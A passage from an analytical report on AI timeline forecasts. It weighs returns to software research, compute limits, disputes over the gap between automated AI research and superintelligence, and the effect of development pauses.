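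These estimates put r, the returns to software research, at about 1.4, though Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r would be lower with a fixed supply of chips. Davidson and Houlden's reduction for methods that depend on scale would lower it to about 0.8. Each doubling would then take about 17% longer than the last. Nine doublings would take nearly seven years instead of 17 months, and progress would slow to about a quarter of its initial speed.

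Even without that reduction, the 90% intervals for r extend below 1 in two of the three areas. The 1.5-year figure is best read as the outcome if the central estimates hold and no shortage emerges.

Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI already does well. AI can work persistently through well-defined problems and combine ideas from many fields. He thinks these abilities would help AI research even more than mathematics, because AI companies care mainly about whether a method works, while mathematicians also want new concepts. For example, he cites AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

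The analogy leaves out that checking a proof by computer often takes little compute, whereas testing a new training method may take a large experiment.

A compute shortage could delay superintelligence only slightly beyond Patel's forecast of 2030, provided the buildout continued. In the earlier example of a company near a compute ceiling, superintelligence takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute than automated AI research. If AI took over research at the end of 2028 and compute grew fourfold a year, superintelligence would arrive at the end of 2030 with a ceiling of 32, and in early 2032 with a ceiling of 2. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the same ceilings would give the end of 2033 and 2038.

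### Disputes about the date and about the gap

The November evidence is mainly about when AI will take over research. As Tadepalli points out, METR measured progress towards automating AI research, but many people with long timelines doubt that automated research would quickly lead to superintelligence. They may think AI would still need data from fields where it can't easily practise, and METR's report gives them little reason to change their minds.

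Patel's change of view also concerns the date of AGI more than the gap between AGI and superintelligence. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, had argued that a huge bottleneck was AI's lack of continual learning, the ability to build up skill through experience as people do at work. He was mainly worried about this missing ability, so his new optimism is weak evidence about how much hardware superintelligence would need.

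Others doubt the short dates because of AI companies' reports on their own work. OpenAI research published in November found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Mother Jones also notes that recent gains came with huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue. If OpenAI's experience is more typical than Anthropic's, dates based on Anthropic's acceleration are probably too early for the industry, though a single company could still reach automated research first.

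Tadepalli draws a similar conclusion from Google DeepMind's newest Gemini models, which have caught up with rivals on public benchmarks. If better internal AI were already decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. But companies don't publish everything they have, and Google may have made up for weaker AI assistance with its large supply of chips.

Naam disputes both the date and the gap. He expects AI to eventually improve itself without human help, but doesn't expect runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough. His doubts about the date come from OpenAI's records of how much research its models can do without help. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he adds data up to October and finds that the length of the tasks the models could do reliably was still growing much more slowly than *AI 2027* had forecast.

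Hardware limits could delay AGI or lengthen the gap between AGI and superintelligence. If progress depends on compute growth, as Erdil and Besiroglu argue, AGI itself would arrive later. The possible hardware shortage in 2028 that Alexander describes could delay AGI if it came before AGI, or lengthen the gap if AI had already taken over research. A forecast that gives only a date for superintelligence, such as Cotra's or Christiano's, doesn't show which of these delays its author has ruled out.

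### What pauses would change

The shortest forecasts depend on developers continuing at full speed. Lifland and colleagues state this condition explicitly, and Mowshowitz says that limits agreed by companies or governments would lengthen the timelines. Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, from early December, reports new proposals to pace development, but also a new frontier model from OpenAI. Up to then, no forecaster appears to have published a later date because developers had delayed training.

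Pausing software improvements would probably delay automated AI research by less than the length of the pause if chips kept arriving. Suppose a company paused for six months while its stock of chips grew at the recent worldwide rate. It would then have about 1.8 times as many chips, equivalent to roughly three months of progress at the old pace. If it resumed at 1.9 times that pace, the delay would be about four and a half months. If its stock of chips also stopped growing during the pause, the delay would be the full six months.
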